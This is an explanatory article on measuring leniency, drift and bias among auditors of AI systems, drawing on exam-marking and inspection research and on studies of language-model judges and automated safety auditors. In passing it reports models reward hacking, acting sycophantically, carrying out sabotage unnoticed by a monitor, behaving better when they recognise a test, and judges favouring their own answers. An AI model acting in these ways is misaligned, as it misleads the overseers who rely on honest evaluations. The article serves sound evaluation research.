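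Other controls tested which part of the earlier job mattered. In one, the model audited a solution and then restated its conclusion instead of repairing anything. This alone lowered false alarms in most combinations, and a real request for a repair often lowered them further. The main source of the effect differed between models, so Mazaheri and Mazaheri don't propose a single mechanism.

They also tested whether the models were copying the tone of the earlier exchange. Most of the earlier audits by the two Qwen models had found no error, which might have encouraged them to approve the next solution. But when Ministral's earlier audit was of a faulty solution, its false alarms fell by a further 4.1 to 5.9 points, whereas copying should have raised them. The other two models gave no consistent result, partly because Qwen3.6-27B usually failed to repair the fault and declared the solution correct.

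Fewer false alarms could mean that the models had become better at telling sound solutions from faulty ones, or that they needed stronger evidence before reporting a fault. To find out which, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also ran the models on 929 faulty solutions. The threshold for reporting a fault rose in all 15 combinations, and the rise was statistically significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. The models' ability to tell sound solutions from faulty ones did not change significantly in any combination. It may still have changed, because the test for it was half as sensitive as the test for the threshold, and most of the estimates showed a slight improvement.

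The share of faulty solutions that the models caught fell slightly after the earlier job, by 0.3 to 1.6 points with the main wording. Trading those catches for fewer false alarms was worthwhile here, because most of the original false alarms had no merit. One researcher read 50 of Ministral's and judged 41 to be simply wrong. The same shift could do harm in a safety audit, where missing a fault may be far worse than reporting a false one.

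When the models could reason at length before answering, the effect was smaller in percentage points but roughly the same in proportion. False alarms started at about 6% for the two Qwen models and fell by 1.3 and 1.1 points. The effect may not extend to all judge models. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma models because instructions to be strict or lenient barely affected them, and on one of these the earlier job raised false alarms by 1.6 points. They tested no closed commercial models and used only maths material.

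The simplest precaution is to start each case with an empty context. If the audit needs to keep its history, the anchors should go through the same process. A judge that marks anchors in a fresh context but marks live cases after a long series of repairs may look stable on the anchors while becoming more lenient on the live cases.

### Drift among examiners

Several researchers, including Congdon and McQueen (2000) in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, have found that individual human markers' severity also changes over time. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed marks from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American school pupils take for university credit. They found that some markers became more or less accurate as the scoring went on, and others changed how they used the grades on the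 scale.

An estimate of an auditor's leniency in one round may poorly predict their leniency in the next. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the markers of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual markers' severity and consistency were not stable, which made it difficult, but not impossible, to predict them from one exam to the next.

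The effect on final scores can still be small. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from the test-scoring company Measurement Inc., reports that drift changed pupils' results by less than one point in total, on scales 432 to 582 points wide. Maths marking was fairly stable. Markers became slightly more severe on short English answers, and on essays they became more severe on some traits and more lenient on others, so some of the changes would have cancelled out. Large exams also use many markers, whose individual shifts partly average out, but this happens much less in an AI audit with two or three reviewers.

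### Inspectors with a new tool or a familiar restaurant

Restaurant inspections resemble AI audits more than exams do, because the inspector has to find the faults and the restaurant can respond. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2013) studies Florida's introduction of a handheld computer for its restaurant inspectors. Inspectors had previously filled in a paper form with 55 broad categories of violation, while the device reminded them of about 1,000 specific violations.

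Inspectors found 11.3% more violations in the first inspection with the device. Jin and Lee argue that this increase came from the inspectors. Restaurants didn't know the device was coming, so their hygiene at that visit should have reflected the inspections they were used to. Inspectors also didn't appear to use the device selectively at restaurants with bad records.

After that first visit, restaurants could adjust. Each previous use of the device reduced the violations found by 5.4%. Jin and Lee treat this as an upper bound on the effect of restaurants' own efforts, because inspectors who expected cleaner kitchens might also have searched less hard. The raw averages were misleading, because recorded violations rose after the device arrived even as restaurants were probably becoming cleaner.

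Inspectors also seem to become less attentive to places they know. After allowing for differences in inspectors' criteria, *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute this mainly to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit.

This complicates handovers between auditors. Suppose the outgoing auditor finds 20 faults in a system they know well, and the incoming auditor finds 23 in the same version. The whole gap could come from the incoming auditor seeing the system for the first time, rather than from a stricter standard. If so, the gap will close as they get used to the system, and a correction based on the handover will make later results look better than they should. Having both auditors also assess a system that is new to them would help separate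 a lasting difference in standards from a temporary difference in attention.

### Better tools can make an unchanged AI system look worse

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, measured how new tools affect people auditing an AI system. They asked 71 students to look for failures in a shopping assistant for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. About half had the help first. One tool suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report.

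With help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the share of the assistant's replies they rated as high or critical risk rose from 14% to 43%. Readers who saw only these results could easily conclude that the assistant had become much less safe.

Both elicitation and scoring probably changed. The students tried a wider range of attacks with the tools, and they also tended to accept the tools' judgments. The second tool flagged a failure in 88.7% of exchanges, although only 16.5% of attempts in those exchanges succeeded. When it flagged a failure, the students gave the same risk rating as the tool 81% of the time. Having the students score recorded conversations with and without the tool would show the change in scoring, but not the improvement in the attacks.

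### Telling the causes apart

The timing of a change offers clues to its cause, and organisers can plan rounds so that different causes leave different patterns.

| Cause | When the auditor's results move | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Over the auditor's first cases, on any system | Have new and experienced auditors assess the same cases |
| Fatigue | Late in a session, with recovery after a break | Randomise the order of cases and place anchors early and late |
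| Familiarity | Over repeated audits of one system | Add an auditor who is new to that system |
| New tools | When the auditor adopts the tool | Test the same version with and without the tool |
| Changed rubric | When the new rubric takes effect | Mark the same records under both rubrics |

The gradual changes are the hardest to detect. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford simulated marks with known patterns of drift and tried to detect those patterns with a Rasch model. They detected practice and fatigue effects more than half the time only when the effects were very large. Learning and familiarity are also easy to confuse when an auditor works on only one system, because the auditor gains experience of auditing and of that system at the same time.

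The effects of sudden changes are easier to measure when the changes are staggered. Florida's seven inspection districts adopted the handheld device on different dates between January and March 2004, so for a few weeks districts that had it could be compared with districts that didn't. An audit organisation that introduces a new tool, a new rubric and a new judge model in the same round can still use anchors to estimate the total drift, but it won't know how much each change contributed.

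A new rubric can also change auditors' severity by different amounts. Sunkavalli had 11 judges give some of the Brazilian essays a single overall mark instead of five separate ones. The resulting change in severity ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks across judges, so a correction estimated for one judge would have been wrong for another. Rewording the rubric left the judges' order of severity largely the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed it much more in English (0.56).

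What to do about the drift also depends on its cause. If an auditor has become more severe through fatigue, it makes sense to adjust the new results back to the old standard. If the auditor has become more severe because a better tool finds real faults, that adjustment would discard the improvement. Retesting the old version with the new tool would be better, because both results would then reflect the more thorough audit.

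## Is an auditor equally lenient with every system?

An auditor's leniency can differ between systems as well as between rounds. One leniency per auditor can't describe the joint test by Singapore and South Korea, for example, where the institutes were much further apart on one agent than on the others. Analysts therefore add a term for each pair of system and auditor:

resultᵢⱼᵣ = qᵢ + λⱼ + γᵢⱼ + noiseᵢⱼᵣ

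As before, q is quality and λ is the auditor's usual leniency, while *r* numbers the repeated audits of the same system by the same auditor. The new term, the interaction γᵢⱼ, is the number of points, positive or negative, that auditor *j* gives system *i* beyond what the system's quality and the auditor's usual leniency explain. Additivity is the special case in which every γᵢⱼ is zero.

| | System X | System Y | X's lead |
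|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Auditor B | 72 | 50 | 22 |
| A's score minus B's | 8 | 20 | |

Under additivity, A would be above B by the same amount on both systems, apart from noise. Here the gaps differ by 12 points:

(70 − 50) − (80 − 72) = 12

The systems' quality and the auditors' usual leniency cancel, so only interaction and noise remain. We can't tell from the 12 points which auditor-system pair is unusual, because A may be generous to Y or harsh on X, or B may be harsh on Y or generous to X.

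### Interaction or noise?

With one result per pair, γᵢⱼ and the noise appear only as a sum. If the noise in each result has a standard deviation of 3 points, the 12-point difference has a standard error of 6 and looks like a probable interaction. If the noise has a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is 16, and a 12-point difference is unremarkable. We can't tell from the four results which standard deviation is right. Adding more systems and auditors doesn't solve this if each pair still has one result, because every new result brings its own interaction term.

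Repeated audits of the same auditor-system pair separate the interaction from noise. The system's quality, the auditor's leniency and the interaction are the same in every repeat, so any spread among the repeats is noise. Suppose each auditor assesses each system four times, the averages match the table, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The 12-point difference then has a standard error of 3, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

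The spread of case-by-case results within a single audit can partly replace repeat audits, because it shows how much the score might change with a different sample of cases. It doesn't show anything that affected the whole run, such as a badly configured tool.

Each repeat must also be a new response from the judge model. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked judge models to score the same answers three times and found that the software relaying the requests had returned a stored copy of an earlier reply in 99.8% of the repeats. If Anand had not checked the reply identifiers, the noise would have appeared to be zero, and every leftover difference would have looked like a real interaction.

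### Quality according to which auditors?

When auditors and systems interact, even the gaps between systems depend on which auditors are chosen. X leads Y by 10 points according to auditor A and by 22 according to B, an average of 16. If auditor C joins and puts Y ahead by 14, X's average lead falls to 6. Each figure is correct for the set of auditors it covers, so "the system's quality" has no single value until someone specifies which auditors it refers to.

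Interactions also make it risky to estimate missing scores in a panel. If B had not assessed Y, an analyst would subtract the 8-point gap on X from A's score of 70 for Y and predict that B would give Y 62, but B's actual score is 50.

Running more test cases doesn't help, because a judge that favours a system favours it on the extra cases too. Anand measured the size of this problem with 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts) and nine judge models, which graded answers from 0 to 5. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the share of variation in the systems' average scores that reflects quality approaches a ceiling:

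variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of interaction)

For MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, the ceiling was 0.60, which implies that the interaction variance was two-thirds as large as the variance in quality. But the nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an older model and a duplicate of another judge served by a different route. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to 0.80, which implies an interaction variance a quarter as large as the variance in quality. The benchmark's reliability therefore depended on the list of judges, which Anand says no published work specifies.

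The form of the question mattered even more. In a test with 11 systems, the ceiling rose to 0.986 when the judges chose the better of two answers. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

Auditors who look alike on average may still disagree about particular cases. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that AI raters varied less than human raters, but the variances involving particular writers were larger for AI. With two tasks and two raters, the reliability coefficient was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for AI.

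### Two auditor models, two systems

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of automated safety auditors. The study used Petri, a tool in which one language model audits another. The auditor model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the environment, such as files and tools. A judge model then scores the transcript. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the audited systems were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both acting as coding agents.

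The table gives average scores from 20 runs per pair, before the researchers gave the auditors any extra material. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and higher scores are worse, so the auditor with the higher score is more severe. Reward hacking means making a project's checks report success without doing the work. Sycophancy means endorsing a faulty code change under pressure from the user.

| Behaviour | Auditor | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 |
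|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| | Grok 4.5 | 3.85 | 4.78 |
| | *Grok's score minus GPT's* | *2.17* | *3.08* |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.70 | 3.35 |
| | Grok 4.5 | 7.40 | 2.35 |
| | *Grok's score minus GPT's* | *1.70* | *−1.00* |

On reward hacking, Grok was the more severe auditor of both systems. The gap between the two auditors' scores was 0.91 points wider when they audited Grok, but the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.9 for that difference, so it could easily be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are also close to the minimum of 1, which can hide a real interaction between auditor and system or produce a spurious one.

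Sycophancy gives better evidence of an interaction because most of the scores are well above the floor. Grok judged DeepSeek more severely than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and judged itself more leniently. Both auditors rated DeepSeek the more sycophantic system, but the gap between the two systems was 5.05 points in Grok's audits and 2.35 in GPT-5.6 Sol's. These gaps differ by 2.70 points, or about three standard errors. The true difference is probably a little larger, because one of Grok's 20 audits of DeepSeek failed for a technical reason and scored 1.

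These differences come from the conversations the auditors created, because neither auditor scored its own work. A separate panel of three models (GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3) scored every record, and the analysis used the average of their scores. The three models agreed moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75), and no humans checked their scores.

Slater and colleagues' statistical model treats each pair of auditor and system as a separate unit, because the two build each conversation together and either can change its direction. The model therefore doesn't estimate a leniency for each auditor.

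### The same auditor with extra material

The experiment mainly tested whether extra material helps an auditor. In one condition, the auditor could browse a real software project for inspiration. In another, it could read transcripts of the system's behaviour on a related benchmark, along with the abstract of that benchmark's paper. The table shows the average reward-hacking scores.

| Auditor | System | Nothing added | Software project | Transcripts |
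|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 1.43 | 4.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.85 | 1.78 | 7.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.78 | 1.32 | 9.07 |

The transcripts raised the score in every pair. The software project sharply lowered the score when Grok was the auditor, and the auditors' scores became almost equal. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores had little room to fall, so they can't show whether the project would have had the same effect there.

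The transcripts themselves probably caused little of the increase, since most of it remained when the researchers gave the auditors only the abstract. When the researchers used another team's instructions, which described reward hacking differently, the transcripts had no effect, although a library of software projects still lowered scores in three of the four pairs.

On sycophancy, extra material changed which system looked worse. With the software project, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score for DeepSeek fell from 5.70 to 4.10, and its average for Grok rose from 3.35 to 5.00. The intervals around the two new averages overlap, so the reversal is uncertain. With 20 runs per pair, many of the averages could be off by a point in either direction.

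The panel lost some results for the third behaviour, going along with harmful instructions. A safety filter on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked the model's audits as a possible cybersecurity risk, except when it had the software project, so Slater and colleagues had to leave both of GPT-5.6 Sol's pairs out of that analysis.

### When two companies test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and on their own. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, described Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) published its own half the same day. Laid out as a panel, the exchange looks like this:

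| Auditor | OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests of misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing and sabotage | The same tests |
| OpenAI | Tests of conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, made-up facts and scheming | The same tests |

Subtracting one auditor's result from another's cancels out a model's quality only if that quality is the same number in both results. Both companies assessed all six models, so the panel seems to have more than enough results to be connected, but the companies tested different things. Anthropic's result for o3 reflects how it handles misuse and sycophancy, while OpenAI's reflects how it handles jailbreaks and made-up facts, so subtracting one from the other doesn't cancel out o3's quality. If o3 beats Claude Opus 4 by more on Anthropic's tests than on OpenAI's, Anthropic may be lenient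 with o3, or o3 may be better at what Anthropic tested.

Neither company claims to have measured the models on a common scale. Bowman and colleagues call the absolute values of their scores "not meaningful", because the scores depend heavily on what a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts led the auditor to look for. But they think clear differences between models usually reflect real differences in behaviour. OpenAI says it did not aim for exact comparisons because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them.

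The two companies' findings still agree in places. Both found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to talk into giving harmful help than o3. Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. OpenAI found that the Claude models handled conflicts between the operator's and the user's instructions best, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Agreement on how models rank is some evidence that the ranking isn't specific to one company's tests, but it doesn't make the two companies' scores directly comparable.

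Even within one company's results, the method may have suited some models better than others. Anthropic ran most of its tests through a text-only set-up it had built for Claude, which almost certainly caused the clear tool-use errors that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of all transcripts. Such a handicap can also make a system look safer. In a test of whether models could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own tools, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

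OpenAI's tests were slanted the opposite way in places, because its testers had designed many of them to find weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. For one test, people had found conversations that broke particular OpenAI models, and the company replayed them to Claude. A model with different weaknesses would do well on that test without being safer.

The scoring also affected the companies' models unequally. OpenAI's automatic grader sometimes marked a polite redirection as a failure to refuse, and it made this error more often with the Claude models. After reading many of the records, OpenAI concluded that these errors caused most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on one jailbreak test. Applying the same leniency correction to every model would have left that gap in place.

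### When the system causes the interaction

An interaction can arise because the system behaves differently with different auditors, even if their standards are the same. OpenAI reports that some reasoning models concluded, without prompting, that they were in a test. If a system recognises that auditor A's scenarios are artificial but takes B's for real work, and behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, A will get better results than B even if they apply the same standards.

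Training can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains a system on A's published tests, and its score from A rises from 70 to 85 while its score from B rises from 60 to 62. The system has learned A's tests, and perhaps little else, so A now appears 13 points more lenient with it relative to B, even though neither auditor has changed.

Repeated audits would confirm that this 13-point interaction is real but would not explain it. To find the cause, B could mark A's records. If B gives the same marks as A, the difference lies in the tests or in the system's behaviour. A could then write new tests of the same kind. If the score falls back towards 70, the system had probably learned the old tests.

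### Do auditors favour their own systems?

The interaction people suspect most is self-favouring, in which an auditor is more lenient with its own system than with others. The auditor could be a company testing its own product or a judge model marking its own answers.

Suppose company A makes system X, which has a true quality of 70, and company B makes system Y, which has a true quality of 74. Each company adds 8 points to its own system's score, but they are otherwise equally lenient.

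| | X (made by A) | Y (made by B) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 78 | 74 |
| Auditor B | 70 | 82 |
| Average | 74 | 78 |

Auditor A wrongly ranks X first, and auditor B makes Y's lead three times its true size. Averaging their scores gives the right order and the right gap of 4 points, because each system gets the bonus from one of its two auditors. But both averages are 4 points too high, and a system that neither company made gets no bonus. A third system with a true quality of 76 would average 76 and rank below Y, despite being the best of the three.

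The protection also disappears if the favours are unequal. If A adds 12 points to its own system and B adds none, X averages 76 and Y averages 74, so the worse system ranks first. In general, with *s* for the favour:

average lead of X = true lead of X + (*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ)/2

The four scores don't determine whether the two favours are equal. Applying the earlier subtraction to the first table gives (78 − 74) − (70 − 82) = 16, which is the sum of the favours. They could be 8 each, but if A adds all 16 points, Y is 12 points better than X, and if B adds them all, X is 4 points better than Y. A third auditor with no stake in either system could find how the 16 points are split by assessing both, provided that it favours neither.

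The same difficulty limits the study in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026). Two models, deepseek-v4-pro and glm-5, each looked for planted rule violations in simulated trading records that it had produced and in records that the other had produced. A model that favoured itself would miss more violations in its own records than in the other's. deepseek-v4-pro found 70.0% of the violations in its own records and 66.7% in the other's, while glm-5 found 58.3% in each.

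The study found no sign of large self-favouring, but with 120 tasks in each group it could reliably detect only differences of about 17 percentage points or more. Xue also notes that each auditor had just one other producer for comparison, so self-favouring can't be distinguished from a difference in how hard the two producers' records are to check. If violations in GLM's records were 10 points harder to find, DeepSeek's model would be about 7 points too lenient on its own records and GLM's would be 10 points too harsh on its own. Adding the two models' results cancels the difference in difficulty, as long as it is the same for both auditors, and leaves a total of −3 points. That total is compatible with neither model favouring itself, and also with one favouring itself and the other being harder on itself.

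An independent measure of quality makes it possible to separate each auditor's favouritism from differences in quality. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine language models answered 596 prompts and scored their own and one another's answers, and three trained people also rated each answer. The analysis predicts a judge's score from the human score and the judge's general leniency, then adds one term for the judge's own answers and another for answers by models of the same family. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own answers than on others'. Averaging doesn't remove unequal favouritism of this kind.

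These estimates depend on the accuracy of the human ratings. If the raters missed some of what made an answer good, a judge that correctly scored its own better answers higher would look biased. That could explain part of the result for strong models such as GPT-4o, though it fits the older GPT-3.5 Turbo less well.

Newer work suggests that simple comparisons exaggerate self-favouring. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, seven of ten judge models rated their own selections above those of other models. This difference was significant for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, while Grok 4.3 and one Qwen model significantly preferred other models' selections. But the models that rated their own selections highly were also the ones whose selections most judges liked. After adjusting for this, the study found no significant self-favouring on average, although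 it still varied considerably between judges.

Errors on hard questions can look like favouritism too, because a judge that gets a question wrong may not be able to see that its answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-favouring as how much more often a judge backs its own wrong answers than wrong answers from a model of similar ability.

Hiding the systems' names may not prevent self-preference. Anthropic's judge model wasn't shown which model it was scoring, except when a model named itself. But *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies the style of the text as one influence on self-preference, and removing a name doesn't change the style.

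Organisers could instead throw out every result in which an auditor assesses its own system. With two companies, that would leave only A's result for Y and B's result for X, which are unconnected and can't be compared. If three companies each assess the other two companies' systems, the panel stays connected. It then has six results for estimating five quantities, which leaves one spare result for checking the model.

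## Can leniency be told apart from failure to find faults?

An auditor who reports few faults may be missing others or judging them too minor to report. Both look like leniency in a panel, but they need different remedies. A stricter rule helps if the auditor has been holding faults back, but an auditor who can't see the faults will mostly raise false alarms under it.

### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

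Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, describes an auditor by two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that the auditor reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the auditor reports. Suppose auditors A and B examine the same 100 cases, of which 30 are faulty, and each reports 20.

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
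|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases reported | 18 | 12 |
| Sound cases reported | 2 | 8 |
| Hit rate | 18/30 = 60% | 12/30 = 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 2/70 = 3% | 8/70 = 11% |
| Cases passed | 80 | 80 |

Both auditors pass 80% of the cases, so the two-way model estimates the same leniency for both. But A found 50% more faults than B and raised a quarter as many false alarms.

In the theory, every case gives the auditor some amount of evidence of a fault. Faulty cases tend to give more, but the amount varies, and the auditor reports any case whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. Detection ability is the average distance between faulty and sound cases on the auditor's scale of evidence. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, that distance is:

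d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A's d′ is 0.25 + 1.90 = 2.15, and B's is −0.25 + 1.20 = 0.95. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. B could match A's 18 hits by lowering its threshold, but it would then also report faults in about 17 of the 70 sound cases. In the earlier experiment with maths verifiers, which used the same distinction, a previous repair job raised the models' thresholds without clearly changing their detection ability.

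Unequal detection ability also breaks additivity, because an auditor's reports depend on how many faults there are to find:

share reported = false-alarm rate + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × share faulty

| Share of cases that are faulty | A reports | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.6% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 60% | 37.1% | 28.6% |

B looks severe with the good system and lenient with the bad one. An analyst who found this interaction might suspect favouritism, although B treats every system the same way. B also understates progress. If a system's fault rate falls from 30% to 10%, A's reports fall by 11.4 points and B's by only 5.7, even when both auditors are stable.

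### Testing auditors on known faults

To separate the threshold from detection ability, analysts need some information about which cases are really faulty, or assumptions that stand in for it.

| Source of information | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Known or planted faults | The faults are as hard to find as natural ones, and the cases counted as sound really are sound |
| Later independent checks | The checks reveal what the auditors missed, including in cases they passed |
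| A statistical model without a known truth | The auditors' errors are unrelated, or related only in ways the model describes |

Testing auditors on cases with known faults gives the most direct measurement, but it requires many cases. If A and B had each examined a different set of 30 faulty cases, the 20-point gap in their hit rates would have a standard error of about 13 points. Cutting that to 5 points would take about 190 faulty cases each.

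An auditor's hit rate also depends on which faults the test contains. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) planted seven kinds of fault in small tables and had language models audit them. The main auditor model reported 65 of the 140 faulty tables, but none of the 20 with duplicated rows or the 20 with a shuffled column. A test with a larger share of those two faults would have given the same auditor a lower hit rate.

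Cases that organisers believe are sound can also have faults. Dong built 74 reports of scientific results that were meant to be free of mistakes, and the auditor model flagged 12. Eight of these flags correctly identified mistakes accidentally introduced while building the test. Counting all 12 as false alarms gives a rate of 16%, but the auditor wrongly flagged only about 6% of the reports without such mistakes. Organisers therefore need to check what an auditor flags in supposedly sound cases before they score it.

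### How two code auditors changed places

Dong's main study, dated November 2026, shows how much a ranking of auditors can depend on the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and a program ran two sets of tests on each one, only one of which the model had seen. Dong counted a function as faulty if it passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones, and as correct if it passed both. The auditor models read 110 faulty functions and 150 correct ones without seeing the hidden tests.

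Each auditor in the table read every function eight times. It could grade a finding as a blocker, which should stop the code from going ahead, or as advisory. Each percentage is the share of functions that received a counted finding in at least one of the eight readings.

| Findings that count | Auditor | Faulty functions reported | Correct functions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockers only | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% |
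| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Any finding | GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.1% | 34.0% |

When only blockers counted, GPT-5.6 Terra caught 33 faulty functions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 4. When any finding counted, Claude caught 65 and GPT caught 38. Dong made no new model calls for the second comparison, so the reversal comes entirely from the rule for counting findings.

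The published rates imply a d′ of about 0.47 for GPT-5.6 Terra, whether we count only blockers or any finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6's d′ is about 0.04 with blockers only and 0.64 with any finding. On blockers alone, Claude would seem unable to tell faulty functions from correct ones, but its advisory findings contain some information about which functions are faulty. The gap between 0.64 and 0.47 is smaller than its standard error, so neither model is clearly better at detection. A finding on a faulty function may also describe something other than the fault that made the function fail.

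The two models also ran under different settings. Claude ran at temperature 0, which made its eight readings nearly identical, while GPT's readings varied and so had more chances to catch something new. With blockers only, eight readings instead of one added 19.3 points to GPT's hit rate and 3.0 to Claude's. The gap between their hit rates was 10.1 points after one reading and 26.4 after eight.

Comparing auditors at the same false-alarm rate avoids the problem of different thresholds. With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty functions than GPT-5.6 Terra (interval 2.9 to 21.3), and their false-alarm rates differed by only 0.3 points. This suggests that Astra is better at detecting faults, although Dong had not planned the comparison in advance.

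Instructions can affect both an auditor's threshold for reporting faults and its ability to detect them. Dong added one sentence to GPT-5.6 Terra's rules, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. The model then caught 30.9 percentage points more of the faulty functions but also reported 20.7 points more of the correct ones, much as it would with a lower threshold. In a separate study of scientific code, Dong changed the task from judging a whole problem to judging one step. The share of correct code reported as faulty fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, while the share of faulty code reported fell only from 87.7% to 72.8%. With a higher threshold alone, the auditor would probably have missed more of the faulty code, so the clearer task seems to have helped it tell correct code from faulty code.

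The functions were short, and passing the hidden tests doesn't prove that code is correct. An AI agent, Claude, designed and ran the studies under Dong's direction, and another model reviewed the reports. But the main hit and false-alarm rates don't depend on a model's opinion, because the hidden tests determined which functions counted as faulty.

### When the truth comes out later

Sometimes a later check shows whether an auditor was right. If organisers check only the reported cases, they learn how often an auditor's reports are correct, but not what the auditor missed. In the first example, 90% of A's reports and 60% of B's are correct. An auditor who reported one blatant fault and ignored the other 29 would score 100%. Checks therefore need to include cases the auditor passed, for example through a random sample.

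In other settings, only the misses come to light, as when a system passes an audit and later fails in use. Suppose incidents eventually reveal all 12 faults that A passed and all 18 that B passed, but nobody checks the 20 cases each auditor reported. If *N* is the unknown number of faulty cases, A has *N* − 12 hits and B has *N* − 18. The rest of their reports are false alarms:

A's false alarms = 20 − (*N* − 12) = 32 − *N*

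B's false alarms = 20 − (*N* − 18) = 38 − *N*

*N* is at most 32, because the number of false alarms can't be negative, and at least 18, because B missed 18 faults. A's hit rate is therefore between 33% and 63%, and B's is between 0% and 44%. Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range. The ranges overlap, but A has six more hits and six fewer false alarms than B for every possible *N*, so A is the better detector.

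*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) applies similar reasoning to radiologists who checked chest X-rays for pneumonia at American veterans' hospitals. Within each hospital, X-rays went to radiologists almost at random, so the radiologists there should have seen similar shares of patients with pneumonia. Later medical records showed which patients were diagnosed with pneumonia soon after a radiologist had cleared them.

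Studies of leniency usually assume that decision-makers differ only in their thresholds. If so, a radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia more often diagnoses it in every patient that a more reluctant colleague would, plus some others. Each extra diagnosis either catches a case the colleague would miss or is a false alarm, so the radiologist who diagnoses more often can't miss more cases.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. Differences in threshold alone can't explain this, because a lower threshold would reduce missed cases. They estimated that skill accounted for 39% of the variation in diagnoses. Their explanation is that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so less skilled radiologists lower their thresholds to compensate. In their model, training did more good than a uniform guideline on when to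 diagnose.

An auditor's severity can likewise be a response to poor detection. If missing a fault has serious consequences, an auditor who struggles to find faults may report anything doubtful and appear strict. Making that auditor adopt an average threshold would reduce false alarms but let through more faults. An analyst also could not treat a switch to this auditor as just a move to a stricter standard, because this auditor would miss some faults that a more lenient one would catch.

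### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to assess two medical tests when nobody knows which patients are ill. For audits, the method needs two auditors and two groups of cases with different fault rates, such as cases from an old and a new version of a system. Both auditors examine every case.

In each group, a case falls into one of four cells: both auditors report it, only A does, only B does, or neither does. The four shares add up to 100%, so each group provides three independent numbers, making six in all. There are also six unknowns: the fault rate in each group, and each auditor's hit rate and false-alarm rate. With π for a group's fault rate, *H* for a hit rate and *F* for a false-alarm rate, the equations for each group are:

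share A reports = π*H*ₐ + (1 − π)*F*ₐ

share B reports = π*H*ᵦ + (1 − π)*F*ᵦ

share both report = π*H*ₐ*H*ᵦ + (1 − π)*F*ₐ*F*ᵦ

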